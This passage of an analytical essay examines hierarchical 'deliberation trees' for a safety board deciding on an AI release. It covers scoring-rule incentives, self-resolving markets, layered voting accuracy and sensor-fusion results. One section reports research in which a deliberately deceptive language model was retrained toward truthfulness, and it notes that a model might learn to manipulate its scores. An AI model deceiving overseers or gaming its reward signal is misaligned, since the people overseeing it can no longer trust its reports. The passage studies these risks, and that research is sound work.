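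A tree of equal groups does poorly on both counts, because the upper managers sit idle while the lower ones read. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe the faster design that Radner proposed. All the managers start at once, each with an equal share of the original items, and each reduces that share to a single result. Half of them then hand their results to the other half, who merge them with their own. The managers who are still working pair off again, and so on until one is left. With N items and P managers, this takes

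N/P + log₂ P

units of time, where a manager can take in one item per unit.

With 64 managers, the board's 729 reports would take 18 units of time, 12 for the managers' initial shares and 6 for merging the results. The tree of nines takes 27 units with 91 managers, and the tree of threes takes 18 units but needs 364 managers. Adding managers soon stops helping, as the delay is 11 units with 256 managers and still 11 with 512.

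In Radner's design, the person at the top reads 12 original reports and 6 combined ones. A safety board might value reading the originals more than the time saved, because members who have read a dozen of them have some idea of what the summaries leave out. A deliberation tree could allow for this by assigning a few experts directly to each higher supervisor.

Radner's speed-up applies to operations that give the same result however people order and group them, such as adding numbers or finding the largest. Adding independent log odds qualifies, as does merging lists of evidence and removing duplicates. Writing a short summary doesn't, because what a supervisor leaves out depends on what else was in the material.

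The number of managers also matters less if they are language models, which cost money only while they run. Radner's design needs 729 + 63 = 792 readings, about 3% fewer than the 819 in the tree of nines.

Managers sit idle less if the board has a stream of questions. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* explains that extra managers produce a faster answer to a single problem, and can also handle a faster flow of work when problems keep arriving. Dewatripont and Bolton (1995) likewise treat delay and throughput as separate reasons for people in a firm to communicate. In the tree of nines, the bottom groups are free again after nine rounds. If the local supervisors can report upward on one question while they read about the next, the board can get an answer every nine rounds, though each answer still takes 27 rounds.

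Radner says little about who should work with whom. Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, start from the time it takes a person to absorb information from someone else. People can shorten this time by specialising in one kind of information. They find that people in efficient networks delegate only when they are overloaded. By that standard, a board that receives a dozen reports should read them itself.

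Specialisation is a reason to sort the board's experts by subject. Suppose the 200 experts who relied on the same test were scattered at random. About 77 of the 81 bottom groups would then contain at least one of them, and supervisors higher up could have to reconcile 77 combined reports that mention the test. If the board seated these experts together, they would fill 23 groups, and their local supervisors would deal with most of the repetition straight away. Similarly, Crémer found that a firm should group its units so that dealings between divisions are as predictable as possible, as Garicano and Prat (2011) report in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*.

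Dividing experts into separate groups also saves work because each expert communicates with fewer people. *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1992), an earlier working-paper version of Bolton and Dewatripont's article, identifies restricted access as an important way to reduce the burden of communication. Here, it reduces the number of readings of colleagues' reports from 265,356 to 3,276. The drawback is that an engineer who has spotted a hole in the system can tell at most eight other experts directly, and everyone else depends on what her supervisor passes on.

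Garicano's *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000) describes a different kind of hierarchy, in which most problems never reach the top. Ordinary workers learn to handle the common, easy problems, and specialists handle the rare, hard ones. Garicano and Prat call this a knowledge hierarchy, and they class Radner's model and Bolton and Dewatripont's as hierarchies of processors. The deliberation tree is also a hierarchy of processors, because every group passes its findings up in condensed form and the higher supervisors need not know more than the lower ones.

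The board could still borrow Garicano's idea of referring difficult problems upward, by having local supervisors pass difficult evidence to the levels above them. Only ten of its 91 supervisors sit above the bottom level, so it could afford the best specialists or the most expensive language models for those positions. The weakness is that the local supervisors, who would be the cheapest readers, would decide which evidence is difficult.

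Garicano and Prat also describe management by exception, in which people work separately until one of them sees something abnormal and calls a meeting. Meetings take time, so the organisation has to decide in advance which signals justify one. A similar rule in a deliberation tree would let a local supervisor send an alarming report in full, straight to the board. Srinivasan and colleagues' tree has no such rule, and adding one would be useful as long as supervisors didn't apply it to every report.

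The models of processing don't account for dishonest managers. Schulte and Grüner write that earlier work treated managers more or less as machines that do what they are programmed to do, and the managers in their own model make mistakes but never lie. Garicano and Prat describe research on incentives and research on limited attention as largely separate. The deliberation tree needs both, because it divides the reading among people whom the principal must also pay to be truthful.

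### Could one language model read everything?

In a model by Geanakoplos and Milgrom, which Garicano and Prat also summarise, managers gather information to allocate resources. The best number of managers first rises with their ability and then falls, because unproductive managers are not worth their wages and a few very productive ones can do the whole job. The same may be true of language models, and a single reader that was good enough would make the tree unnecessary.

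At a page and a half each, the board's 729 reports come to about 550,000 words. That is very roughly 730,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Some commercial models accept a million tokens at once, so one model could process all the reports together, and the board may not need a tree if capacity is the only concern. But a model that accepts a thousand pages may not use the last hundred as well as the first, and only experiments can show whether it does.

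A single AI supervisor would not speed up the queue, however, because the experts do nearly all the reading. A running summary would cut each expert's reading to one document, but human experts would still have to wait for 729 rounds. This argument is much weaker if the experts are also AI systems, because at a minute per round the whole queue would take about 12 hours.

The better argument for a tree is that people can check parts of it. A board member can pick one local supervisor, read the nine original reports in an hour and a half, and judge whether the combined report is fair. If a single model summarized all 729 reports instead, a board that doubted the summary would have to read every report to find out what the model had missed. Reading a sample would help little, because any two-page summary has to leave out most of what the reports contain.

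Twelve such checks would take 18 hours. If 20 of the 81 bottom-level reports were seriously misleading, twelve random checks would catch at least one about 98% of the time. If only one were misleading, they would catch it 15% of the time. Spot checks can therefore expose widespread careless supervision, but they would probably miss a single bad supervisor.

One long-context model could give the board the same benefit if it summarised the reports nine at a time and kept the intermediate summaries, which would make it a tree with the same model as every supervisor. A larger context window mainly allows larger groups. With nine groups of 81, for example, there would be only ten supervisors, including the board, but a member would need thirteen and a half hours to check one group's report.

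## Why would experts and supervisors report truthfully?

An expert who wants attention may exaggerate, and a busy one may send a number without an explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues rely on payment to prevent both. The payments follow a formula under which experts and supervisors expect to earn the most by stating what they believe.

### Paying for a belief

Economists call a payment formula a proper scoring rule if experts expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Some sensible-looking formulas are not proper. For example, suppose the principal paid each expert the probability he had given to the actual outcome. An expert who believed a claim was 70% likely to be true would expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting 70%, but 0.70 from reporting 100%.

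The log score pays the natural logarithm of that probability instead. If p is the expert's true belief and q is the one he reports, he expects

p ln q + (1−p) ln(1−q)

which is highest when q = p. With a true belief of 70%, he expects −0.61 from reporting 70%, −0.69 from reporting 50% and −0.76 from reporting 90%. Exaggerating to 90% is therefore worse for him than claiming to know nothing.

In a group, each expert should be paid only for what his report adds to the earlier ones. A market scoring rule does this by paying him for the change in the score, which in the deliberation mechanism is the score of the supervisor's belief. If an expert's report moves her belief in a claim from 50% to 70%, he earns ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.337 if the claim proves true and ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.511 if it proves false. If 70% is the right probability, his expected payment is 0.7 × 0.337 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082. Her previous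 belief is already fixed when he reports, so subtracting its score doesn't change which report is best for him.

The principal multiplies these amounts by a number that Srinivasan and colleagues call the liquidity parameter. For this update, the multiplier must be above 1/0.082, or about 12.2, to compensate the expert for a rationale that takes one unit of effort. At that multiplier, he loses 6.2 units if the claim proves false, so he must be willing to owe the principal money.

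### Why experts would withhold their reasons

The supervisor earns a log score for every belief she states, relative to the prior's score. Theorem 4 shows that she does best by stating her true belief each time, whatever the experts do, because each statement earns its own proper score. If the experts are truthful, her true belief matches the latest expert's (Theorem 5).

This gives the experts a reason to withhold their evidence. Expert A's report moves the supervisor's estimate to 82% whether or not A explains it, and A's pay depends only on that change. According to Theorem 6, A will send only the number if writing a rationale takes any effort.

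The supervisor would want the rationales because they raise her expected score (Theorem 7), but the gain can be small. In the earlier example with four experts who share half their information (τ = 1, ρ = 0.5, α = 1), rationales raise her expected score after the fourth report by about 0.034.

Because she has announced that she won't change her stated belief for a report without a rationale, A now earns nothing by reporting a bare number. A therefore compares the pay for an explained report with the effort of explaining it. By Theorem 8, if the multiplier is high enough, there is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which every expert writes a rationale and everybody is truthful. In such an equilibrium, nobody can expect to gain by changing only their own behaviour, and people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

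However, the rule requires the supervisor to act against Theorem 4. Suppose she is at 77%, expert C reports 95% without a rationale, and she believes him. She then expects to lose 0.12 by staying at 77%, more than three times what the rationales were worth to her after the fourth report. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that she can commit to the rule in advance. The principal could help with software that locks her stated belief until a rationale arrives.

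The size of the multiplier is also a problem. In Theorem 8, it depends on the average payment over all the updates an expert might cause, and that average falls quickly as new information runs out. With the same parameters and a rationale that costs one unit, the multiplier must exceed about 5 for the first expert, 14 for the second, 67 for the fourth and nearly 2,300 for the ninth.

An average is the right test for an expert who must decide whether to make the effort before he knows his conclusion, but Expert B already knows his. He would correct the supervisor from 82% to 77%, for an expected reward of 0.0076 before the multiplier. At a multiplier of 14, that is about a tenth of a unit, less than the unit he would spend explaining himself, so he would stay silent and the supervisor would stay at 82%. The proof of Theorem 8 doesn't cover this case. A real group would need much higher multipliers,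 or a separate fee for rationales, to get experts to report small corrections.

### Honest beliefs, doubtful reasons

The equilibrium in Theorem 8 is strict for beliefs, so an expert who misstates his belief expects to earn less. It is only weak for rationales, because an expert earns the same with any rationale that fits his stated belief.

A's log odds of 1.5 come from the shared study (+1.0) and her own finding (+0.5). Suppose she reports 82% but writes that all of it comes from private work. The supervisor still moves to 82%, and A's pay is unchanged. But B doesn't see the study in her rationale, so he counts it as new evidence. He adds 1.0 − 0.3 to her 1.5 and honestly reports 2.2, or 90%, when the correct answer is 77%. A's lie has caused the double-counting that rationales were supposed to prevent.

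The theorem also assumes that a false rationale takes as much effort to write as a true one. If a careful explanation takes three hours and a plausible invention takes ten minutes, the expert strictly prefers the invention.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose also paying each expert a suitably scaled share of the supervisor's future log score. A would then lose by misleading B, since on the combined evidence the supervisor's expected score is 0.073 lower at 90% than at 77%. They propose this in one sentence, without proof. The payment gives no added incentive for truthful reporting to the last expert in a group, who has no successors, and little to an expert who doubts that anyone else has read the same study.

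Another option is to score the text itself. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) treats a written report as a set of estimates on separate points, such as whether a proof is correct, and scores them with a proper scoring rule. In the board's case, someone would have to check afterwards whether A had used the study, which may be easier than judging her whole argument.

### Experts who fear risk or want a particular decision

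All of these results assume that experts care only about their average pay. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a scoring rule that is proper for such experts can still give a risk-averse expert a reason to misreport.

An expert with constant risk aversion r would pay about r/2 units to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses her one unit. Under the log score with multiplier a, she maximises her expected utility by moving the supervisor's log odds only 1/(1 + ra) of the way to her true belief. With r = 0.1 and a multiplier of 5, A would move the supervisor two-thirds of the way and report 73% instead of 82%. At the fourth expert's multiplier of 67, an expert with the same risk aversion would move the supervisor only 13% of the way. The high multipliers that pay for rationales therefore make cautious experts hold back most of their disagreement with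 the supervisor.

The 2026 paper describes a known remedy, which is to apply the inverse of the expert's utility function to the payments. This restores the incentive to report honestly, but the principal has to know how much each expert dislikes risk.

Some experts will also care what the board decides. Suppose the board blocks any release with a risk above 80%, and A works for the company. By reporting 79% instead of 82%, she would lose an expected 0.0024 before the multiplier, which is tiny compared with a bonus that depends on the release. Proper scores punish small lies far less than large ones, and near a threshold a small lie is enough to change the decision. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies experts who face a proper score and also have a second source of payoff. Under the decision rule that is best for the principal, honesty is then no longer the experts' best policy.

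### Extending the payments to a tree

Srinivasan and colleagues claim that the tree is strictly truthful for beliefs because a proper scoring rule ultimately scores every belief. The following analysis of that step is not theirs.

It is plausible that a local supervisor would report truthfully, because she would be paid both for accuracy in her own group and for improving the belief of the supervisor above, and honesty serves her best in both roles. But each payment depends on what information is new to one group, and that information may already be known elsewhere in the tree.

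Suppose nine groups under one higher supervisor all find the same study, worth +1.0. In each group, the first expert to report it moves the local supervisor from 50% to 73% and can expect to earn 0.11. The principal therefore pays nine people a total of about 1.0, before the multiplier, for one piece of evidence. In a single queue, only the first of them would earn anything for it. If the 200 experts who relied on one test were in 77 different groups, the principal would pay for that test 77 times at the lowest level and up to ten more times at higher levels.

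The extra cost may be tolerable, but the effect on effort is more worrying. In a single queue, an expert who expects others to have read the obvious study has to find something else to earn money. In a tree, he can earn money from that study as long as he reports it before the eight colleagues in his group. The payments reward him for finding what his group lacks, even if 76 other groups already have it.

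The local supervisors have the opposite problem. The first of the nine to report upward moves the higher supervisor to 73%. If the other eight groups found only the study, their supervisors can't move her any further, so they would earn nothing for a combined rationale and would rather not write one. She then can't tell whether those groups agreed, found nothing or didn't try.

Paying everyone for the change in the root's belief would remove the duplicate payments. But an expert's pay would then depend on whether two supervisors passed on her evidence, and someone would have to trace the evidence through their reports.

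The combined rationale is the weakest part of the argument. In Theorem 8, the supervisor states only her beliefs, not a rationale. In a tree she has to write one, and its honesty has only the weak guarantee that applies to experts. She could leave the study out, or credit it to the wrong expert, and earn the same as long as the text fitted her belief. The next supervisor would then count the study twice and honestly report the resulting belief. The root can therefore be badly wrong even if everyone in the tree states their beliefs truthfully.

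### When nobody ever learns the answer

If the board blocks the release, nobody can observe whether criminals would have misused the system within a year, so the principal can't compute any log scores.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed payments for such cases. The randomly stopped version of the deliberation mechanism is based on their market, and both treat the final forecast as the truth. If the final forecast is 70%, the principal pays each earlier forecaster 70% of what he would have earned if the claim were true plus 30% of what he would have earned if it were false. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.

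Experts may misreport because they can influence the final forecast, which determines their pay. Suppose A believes 70% and the market stands at 50%. If she reports honestly and the final forecast is 70%, she earns 0.082. If she reports 90% and the others follow her to 90%, she earns 0.368, because the formula rewards confident agreement more than uncertain agreement. If they bring the forecast back to 70%, she loses 0.071. Hiding her report from the final forecaster doesn't solve the problem, because she would then shade it towards the prior.

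The 2023 paper solves this by making sure that the final forecaster knows enough that A doesn't. Each later expert brings independent evidence, and together they outweigh her influence. The paper proves that honesty is strictly best for her if at least k independent pieces of evidence arrive after her report, and gives a formula for k. If each later expert has a yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time, the formula gives k = 6. If the clues come in four strengths, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% when the claim is true and the same probabilities in reverse order when it is false, the formula gives k = 53. These numbers are enough to guarantee honesty, but smaller ones might also work in practice.

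Even k = 6 is awkward for a group of nine, because six experts would receive a flat fee and only three would have a financial reason to be accurate. Scoring the bottom groups against the root's final belief would fit a tree better, since the root draws on hundreds of other experts, but nobody has analysed that arrangement.

A more basic problem is that the proof needs independent evidence, while the deliberation tree exists because experts' evidence overlaps. In 2023, Srinivasan and colleagues also required every expert's evidence to have some minimum strength. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 1, the experts after the first add, in total, no more new information than she did, however many there are, so they can't outweigh her. If everyone has read the same flawed study, the final belief contains its error, and an expert who notices the flaw may lose money for saying so. Srinivasan and colleagues expect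 that rationales would help, because later experts could correct a misleading one, but they don't prove it.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) argues that an adviser should influence the decision but not the answer used to score her. In the setting it studies, when the principal scores all advisers against one shared final record, the extra pay for honesty over lying shrinks exponentially as the advisers' information becomes more redundant. That extra pay stays constant if the principal instead scores each adviser against an answer built without her report. Higher pay can outweigh an adviser's limited interest in the decision, but it can't overcome her influence over the answer, because it raises her gain from manipulation just as much as her gain from honesty.

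A tree could get such answers from its own bottom groups. They don't see one another's reports, so the principal could score each group against the final beliefs of the others. The 2023 paper considers a similar design with separate parallel markets, but rejects it as inefficient because each market would hold only part of the information. A tree already has this inefficiency, and it recombines the parts higher up. It would still be a problem if the groups shared evidence.

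All these methods are forms of peer prediction, which rewards people according to how their reports relate to other people's. A common weakness is that people can agree perfectly by all giving the same empty answer. In the 2023 market, doing so is still an equilibrium, but it earns nothing because nobody improves on the previous forecast. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) scores the sources behind a language model's summary. It rewards agreement between sources on the same claim and subtracts their agreement across different claims, so a source gains nothing by always saying yes.

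It is unclear whether self-resolving markets work in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, objects that such a market is a bubble with no fundamental value. It also describes a prediction market on scientific replications that was right 75% of the time. The organisers settled this market at its final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected the real results to decide their pay, so their accuracy isn't evidence of how traders would do in a market they knew would settle itself.

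### Checking work level by level

Many tasks have an answer that a second person can check, such as whether a message is spam. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) proves that, for these tasks, a hierarchy of any depth can keep workers honest. Each worker does several small tasks, and reducing errors takes effort. The workers don't report beliefs or reasons about one shared claim.

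In the simplest approach, one supervisor checks some of the workers by redoing one task from each, and fines those whose answers differ from hers. Let k be the number of tasks per worker, ε the highest acceptable error rate, C the fine, and s the marginal effort per task of reducing the error rate, measured at ε. Workers are careful enough if each one's chance of being checked is above sk/C. For a given fine, the number of checks therefore grows in proportion to the number of workers. If the required chance is 10%, the supervisor needs 73 checks for 729 workers and 729 checks for 7,290.

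In the hierarchy, each worker above the bottom level does one task in common with each worker directly below. The check compares their two answers, so the checker also does useful work and nobody needs questions with known answers. With nine workers under each checker, the supervisor at the top does nine tasks, no matter how many workers there are in total.

The obvious worry is that checkers may be careless too. De Alfaro and colleagues show that all workers keep their error rates below ε if

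C ≥ sk/(1−2ε)

and ε is below one half. The argument runs down the tree. The top supervisor's own error rate is below ε, so a worker she checks does best by staying below ε as well. That worker is then a good enough checker for the next level, and so on. The supervisor at the top may make mistakes, as long as she makes them less often than ε.

For example, suppose that halving the error rate always takes the same effort, each worker does nine tasks and the target is 10%. Then s = 10 and, by the bound, the fine must be at least 112.5, in the same units as effort. The table gives the error rates workers would choose at three sizes of fine if the top supervisor made no mistakes and each task had two possible answers.

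| Fine | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112.5 | 8.0% | 9.5% | 9.9% | just under 10% | just under 10% |
| 100 | 9.0% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| 60 | 15.0% | 21.4% | 26.3% | 31.6% | 40.7% |

With a fine of 100, the error rates miss the target slightly but stabilize. With a fine of 60, each level's carelessness makes the level below more careless, and the hierarchy fails. A principal who is unsure how much effort the tasks take should therefore set the fine well above the bound.

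People who did nothing wrong can also be fined. If a worker and her checker each make mistakes 10% of the time, their answers differ 18% of the time. With a fine of 112.5, she can expect to lose about 20 units, roughly equal to her effort on the nine tasks, and her basic pay would have to make up for that loss.

For numerical answers, such as grades, de Alfaro and colleagues use a fine that grows with the squared difference between the worker's answer and the checker's. If the checker is unbiased, the checker's random errors add the same expected fine whatever the worker does, so the worker's best level of effort doesn't depend on how precise the checker is.

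The results allow for differences in skill. If workers are proficient on average, every proficient worker still does best by being careful, though there is no guarantee that the others do. Workers must also know which level they are on. Otherwise, with 819 workers in groups of nine, each would think there was only about a 1% chance that the top supervisor was checking her, and everyone could benefit from giving the same answer to everything. When workers know their levels, those just below the top supervisor know that an honest person will check them, those further down know that careful people will check them, and honesty is the only equilibrium.

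The proof assumes that a worker's mistakes are independent of her checker's. If the same trick question fools both, they agree and nobody pays a fine. Copies of one language model would therefore check one another poorly. The result also assumes that workers don't cooperate to cheat.

Parts of a rationale are checkable in this sense, but an estimated probability that criminals will misuse a system isn't, since a second expert may honestly disagree. For each local supervisor, a higher supervisor could pick one original report and check whether the combined rationale mentions the sources that report cites. For a higher supervisor with nine subordinates, this would take about an hour and a half of extra reading. It would give local supervisors a reason to record the evidence faithfully, which the deliberation tree's payments don't provide, but it wouldn't give them a reason to weigh that evidence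 well.

### What payment means for an AI expert

An AI serving as an expert has no use for money, so its incentive would have to be a reward during training. A developer would score the model's answers to many questions and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Theorem 6 is then less of a concern, because a developer can instruct a model to write a rationale. The multipliers are also less useful. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) notes that getting truthful information is simple if rewards have no limit, but many training methods rescale or cap rewards, so multiplying them by 67 may change little.

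*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used peer prediction as a training reward. Several models answer the same question, and a separate predictor model estimates how likely model A's answer is, with and without seeing model B's. Model B scores well if its answer makes model A's easier to predict. If all the models and predictors share the same prior, answering honestly is an equilibrium with the highest expected payoff. With many varied models and predictors, this holds approximately even when their priors differ.

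One experiment started with a model of 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive, and trained it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The model regained most of its lost truthfulness, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model of that size, or one of 7 billion parameters, to judge the answers directly worked less well. This is encouraging for oversight by weaker systems, because it shows that the scores can pick out better answers. But the training used a fixed set of ranked answers, so we don't know whether a model trained against the scores for longer would learn to manipulate them.

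Paying people also differs in principle from training models. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that mechanism design takes a person's preferences as given and makes honesty the most rewarding choice in a particular situation. Training changes the model's preferences, and the developer needs the resulting honesty to generalise to other situations. The board can promise a human expert a payment that depends on what happens after the release. But it can train an AI expert only on questions whose answers the board can already score, and must then hope the model is equally honest about the new system.

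## Is a tree less accurate than asking everyone directly?

Even if everyone in a tree is truthful, the board may get a less accurate answer than it would by questioning all the experts itself. The loss of accuracy depends on what the supervisors report to the level above them.

Suppose nine experts, in three groups of three, judge a claim independently and are each right 60% of the time. Each "yes" adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to the log odds that the claim is true, and each "no" subtracts 0.41. All three experts in one group say yes, as does one in each of the other groups, so the group totals are +1.22, −0.41 and −0.41. If the local supervisors report these totals, the board adds them and gets 0.41, a 60% probability that the claim is true, just as it would from the nine separate reports. If they report only their groups' verdicts, the board receives one yes and two noes, and rejects a claim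 that five of the nine experts accepted.

### Exact totals lose nothing

When the experts' evidence is independent given the truth, their log odds add up to the same total however the experts are grouped. A tree of any depth is then as accurate as direct questioning, provided each supervisor passes up the exact total. With three equally reliable experts, the total has only four possible values, so a local supervisor can report it exactly to the board just by adding "unanimous" or "split" to her verdict.

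Supervisors must count the prior only once. Suppose everyone starts at 10%, or −2.2 in log odds, and each of three groups finds independent evidence that adds 1.0. Each group ends at −1.2 and reports 23%. Adding the three groups' log odds gives −3.6, or 3%, which is too low because it counts the prior three times. The correct answer is −2.2 + 3.0 = 0.8, or 69%. A higher supervisor should subtract the prior from each group's log odds, add the results, and then add the prior back once.

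Overlapping information need not cause a loss either, if the overlap is regular. In the equal-overlap model of Srinivasan and colleagues, a reader who sees only t beliefs divides the total evidence by 1 + (t−1)ρ. They don't apply this formula to a tree, but the extension is short. With ρ = 0.5, a group of two divides its total by 1.5, so groups whose evidence totals 2.2 and 1.4 report 1.47 and 0.93. A higher supervisor who knows the group sizes multiplies both reports by 1.5 to recover the totals, adds them, and divides by 2.5, the divisor for four experts. She gets 1.44, or 81%, the same as someone who saw all four beliefs.

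A supervisor who doesn't undo the groups' discounts can reach a badly wrong answer, because averaging out private errors makes combined beliefs overlap much more than individual ones. At ρ = 0.5, the combined beliefs of any two groups of nine overlap by 90%, and one level higher the overlap is about 99%. Suppose every supervisor in the board's tree treats the reports she reads as coming from single experts with an overlap of 50%. If the claim is true and a typical expert moves from 50% to 73%, the log odds at the top will average 5.8 (99.7%), when they should average 2.0 (88%).

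The correction also relies on equal overlap throughout. The overlap is unequal when 200 of the 729 experts share one test, so the board would still need the rationales.

### What a layered vote loses

Most of the mathematics on trees is about votes rather than beliefs. It applies to a deliberation tree only if the supervisors round their conclusions to "likely" or "unlikely", which busy people may well do.

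Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 applies to voters who judge independently. If each is more likely than not to be right, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each is more likely to be wrong, it approaches zero.

For the nine experts, the direct majority is right 73.3% of the time. In three groups of three, each group is right with probability

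3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

and the majority of the groups is right with probability

3 × 0.648² × 0.352 + 0.648³ = 0.716

The two methods disagree only when the vote is five to four and the winning side has three votes in one group and one in each of the others. The tree overturns a correct majority 5.4% of the time and a wrong majority 3.6% of the time, so it is 1.8 percentage points less accurate than asking everyone directly.

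*Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (Böttcher and Kernell, 2021) proves that a direct majority is always more accurate than a layered one if the voters are independent, equally competent, and each right more than half the time. When each voter's accuracy is near 50%, the gap widens as levels are added. The gap disappears when the voters are almost always right.

The percentages understate the loss when accuracy is already high, so *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* (Kao and Couzin, 2019) uses the effective group size instead. This is the number of people voting directly who would be as accurate as the layered group. The nine experts in three groups are as accurate as about seven and a half direct voters. The table applies both measures to the board's 729 experts.

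| Group size | Levels | Accuracy if each expert is right 52% of the time | Effective group size at 52% | Accuracy if each expert is right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 71.6% | about 200 | 92.3% |
| 9 | 3 | 77.2% | about 350 | 96.9% |
| 27 | 2 | 81.0% | about 480 | 98.6% |
| 729 (no tree) | 1 | 86.0% | 729 | 99.7% |

Groups of three save the most reading time, but here they waste more than two-thirds of the experts, while the tree of nines wastes about half. If each expert is right 60% of the time, the tree of nines is still wrong only about once in 10,000 questions, so the board would have little reason to care that a direct vote is more accurate. A layered vote reduces accuracy the most when experts are barely better than chance, which may be the case for rare catastrophes.

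Böttcher and Kernell also settle an old question by showing that, for a given number of voters and levels, accuracy is lowest when the groups are the same size at every level. This result is asymptotic, but their numerical checks show that it also holds for small electorates. Their example is the same tree as the board's, in which 729 voters form nine groups of nine groups of nine.

This is because a minority needs the fewest votes to win when groups are the same size at every level. With 81 voters, a direct majority takes 41 votes. In three groups of 27, 28 well-placed votes are enough, and in nine groups of nine, 25 are enough. In the board's tree, 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 votes out of 729 can decide the outcome. But other shapes with three levels don't help much. Using groups of three at the bottom two levels and sending 81 reports to the board would raise accuracy from 77.2% to 79.2% for experts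 who are right 52% of the time. Kao and Couzin likewise find that group size usually matters less than whether there are groups at all.

### Wide trees and deep trees

Engineers have studied the same problem for sensor networks, where each sensor sends a short message towards a central computer that must detect some event. In *Data Fusion Trees for Detection*, Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008) reach a more favourable conclusion than the voting theorists. They hold the rate of false alarms below a fixed limit and measure how fast the probability of missing the event falls as they add sensors with independent observations. That probability falls exponentially in a flat network, and a tree can match the flat network's rate if its number of levels stays fixed and almost all of its nodes are sensors rather than intermediaries. If the intermediaries send only one bit, a yes or a no, such a tree can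 still come as close to that rate as the designer likes.

A network with two large groups shows how a tree's chance of missing an event can shrink as fast as a flat network's. The central computer raises the alarm if either group does, so the overall false-alarm rate stays below 2% if each group's rate is below 1%. The computer misses the event only if both groups miss it, so the two probabilities multiply. If each group of n/2 sensors misses with a probability that shrinks like e^(−cn/2), both miss with a probability that shrinks like e^(−cn), as in a flat network of n sensors. With many groups, this rule would raise too many false alarms, so the designer has to tune a threshold at every level. Part of the loss in a layered vote therefore comes from using a plain majority at each level where another threshold would suit the question better.

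The favourable result depends on conditions that the board's tree doesn't meet. One-bit messages reduce accuracy if groups stay small. Tay and colleagues analyse a network in which each intermediary merges two sensors' readings into one bit. By their formulas, if each sensor is right 60% of the time, this network needs about 38% more sensors than a flat one to reduce misses at the same rate. The result also depends on treating false alarms and misses separately. If the goal is to minimise the overall probability of error, a tree with more than one level generally does strictly worse than a flat network.

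Deep trees are worse still. In a balanced binary tree, where every node merges two messages, the number of levels grows with the number of sensors. *Error Probability Bounds for M-ary Relay Trees* (2012) gives a decay exponent of √N for such a tree with N sensors. Quadrupling the sensors therefore only doubles the exponent, whereas in a flat network the exponent would quadruple. *Error Probability Bounds for Binary Relay Trees with Crummy Sensors* (2011) reports the same rate when some sensors fail.

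These results suggest that a growing tree should become wider rather than deeper. But the amount one person can read limits the group size, so adding many more experts requires adding levels. With groups of nine, each extra level multiplies the number of experts by nine, but it multiplies the smallest number who can decide a layered vote by only five. The remedy that stays within the reading limit is for each group to send more than a verdict to the level above.

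### When a layered vote does better

Böttcher and Kernell's theorem assumes that voters are independent, equally competent and certain to vote. Dropping these assumptions can reverse the result.

A tree can be more accurate than a direct vote when some people abstain. Böttcher and Kernell consider three groups of five, in which two voters are absent from each of two groups and everyone votes in the third. If members of the two depleted groups are each right with probability 0.9, and members of the full group with probability 0.1, a direct vote is right about 68% of the time, because five of the eleven voters are usually wrong. A layered vote is right about 95% of the time, because each group gets one vote no matter how many of its members turn up. Something similar could happen if the best-informed engineers were too busy to answer the board. But the layered vote does better here only because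 the groups with absent members are also the more competent ones. If everyone is equally competent, direct voting remains better even when turnout is uneven. A board that knew which specialisms had sent few answers could also give their votes more weight without building a tree.

Shared errors are probably the more important case. Kao and Couzin model animals that decide in groups, such as fish in a school. Each animal has two cues. One is the same for every animal, and each animal gets its own independent reading of the other. In their main example, the shared cue is right half the time, so it is worthless, and the independent cue is right 65% of the time. Each animal follows the independent cue with probability 0.6 and the shared one otherwise.

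An individual in this example is right 59% of the time. A direct vote is right 62% of the time with five voters but only 53% with 51, because the shared cue nearly always decides the vote in a large group.

Splitting the 51 individuals into subgroups helps because it discards information, which makes the large group behave more like a small one. The best arrangement that Kao and Couzin find has one subgroup of 45 and six subgroups of one individual each. Its effective group size is 18.4, and it decides correctly about 58% of the time. If the subgroups must be roughly equal in size, the best number of subgroups is often close to the square root of the group size, which is the worst number when everyone's information is independent.

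This is weak support for a tree. The best grouping of 51 individuals is still slightly less accurate than one individual picked at random, and clearly less accurate than five. Grouping only partly makes up for not knowing which cue each person followed. If everyone said which cue they had followed, a reader could count the shared cue once, take a majority of the roughly 31 independent readings, and be right about 95% of the time.

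In Kao and Couzin's model, the shared cue reaches every subgroup, and they note that nobody yet understands what happens when correlated information is concentrated in some of them. The board's example suggests that the effect could be large. Suppose the test that 200 experts relied on is misleading and all 200 vote the wrong way, while the other 529 vote independently and are each right 60% of the time. A direct vote would then produce, on average, about 317 correct votes and 412 wrong ones, and would almost certainly mislead the board. If the 200 sit together, they fill 22 bottom groups and part of another, so they control two, and probably three, of the nine reports that reach the board. The layered majority is then right more than 95% of the time. But whoever assigns the seats has to know who relied on the test, and a board that knew this could count the 200 as one report.

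### Supervisors who weigh the experts

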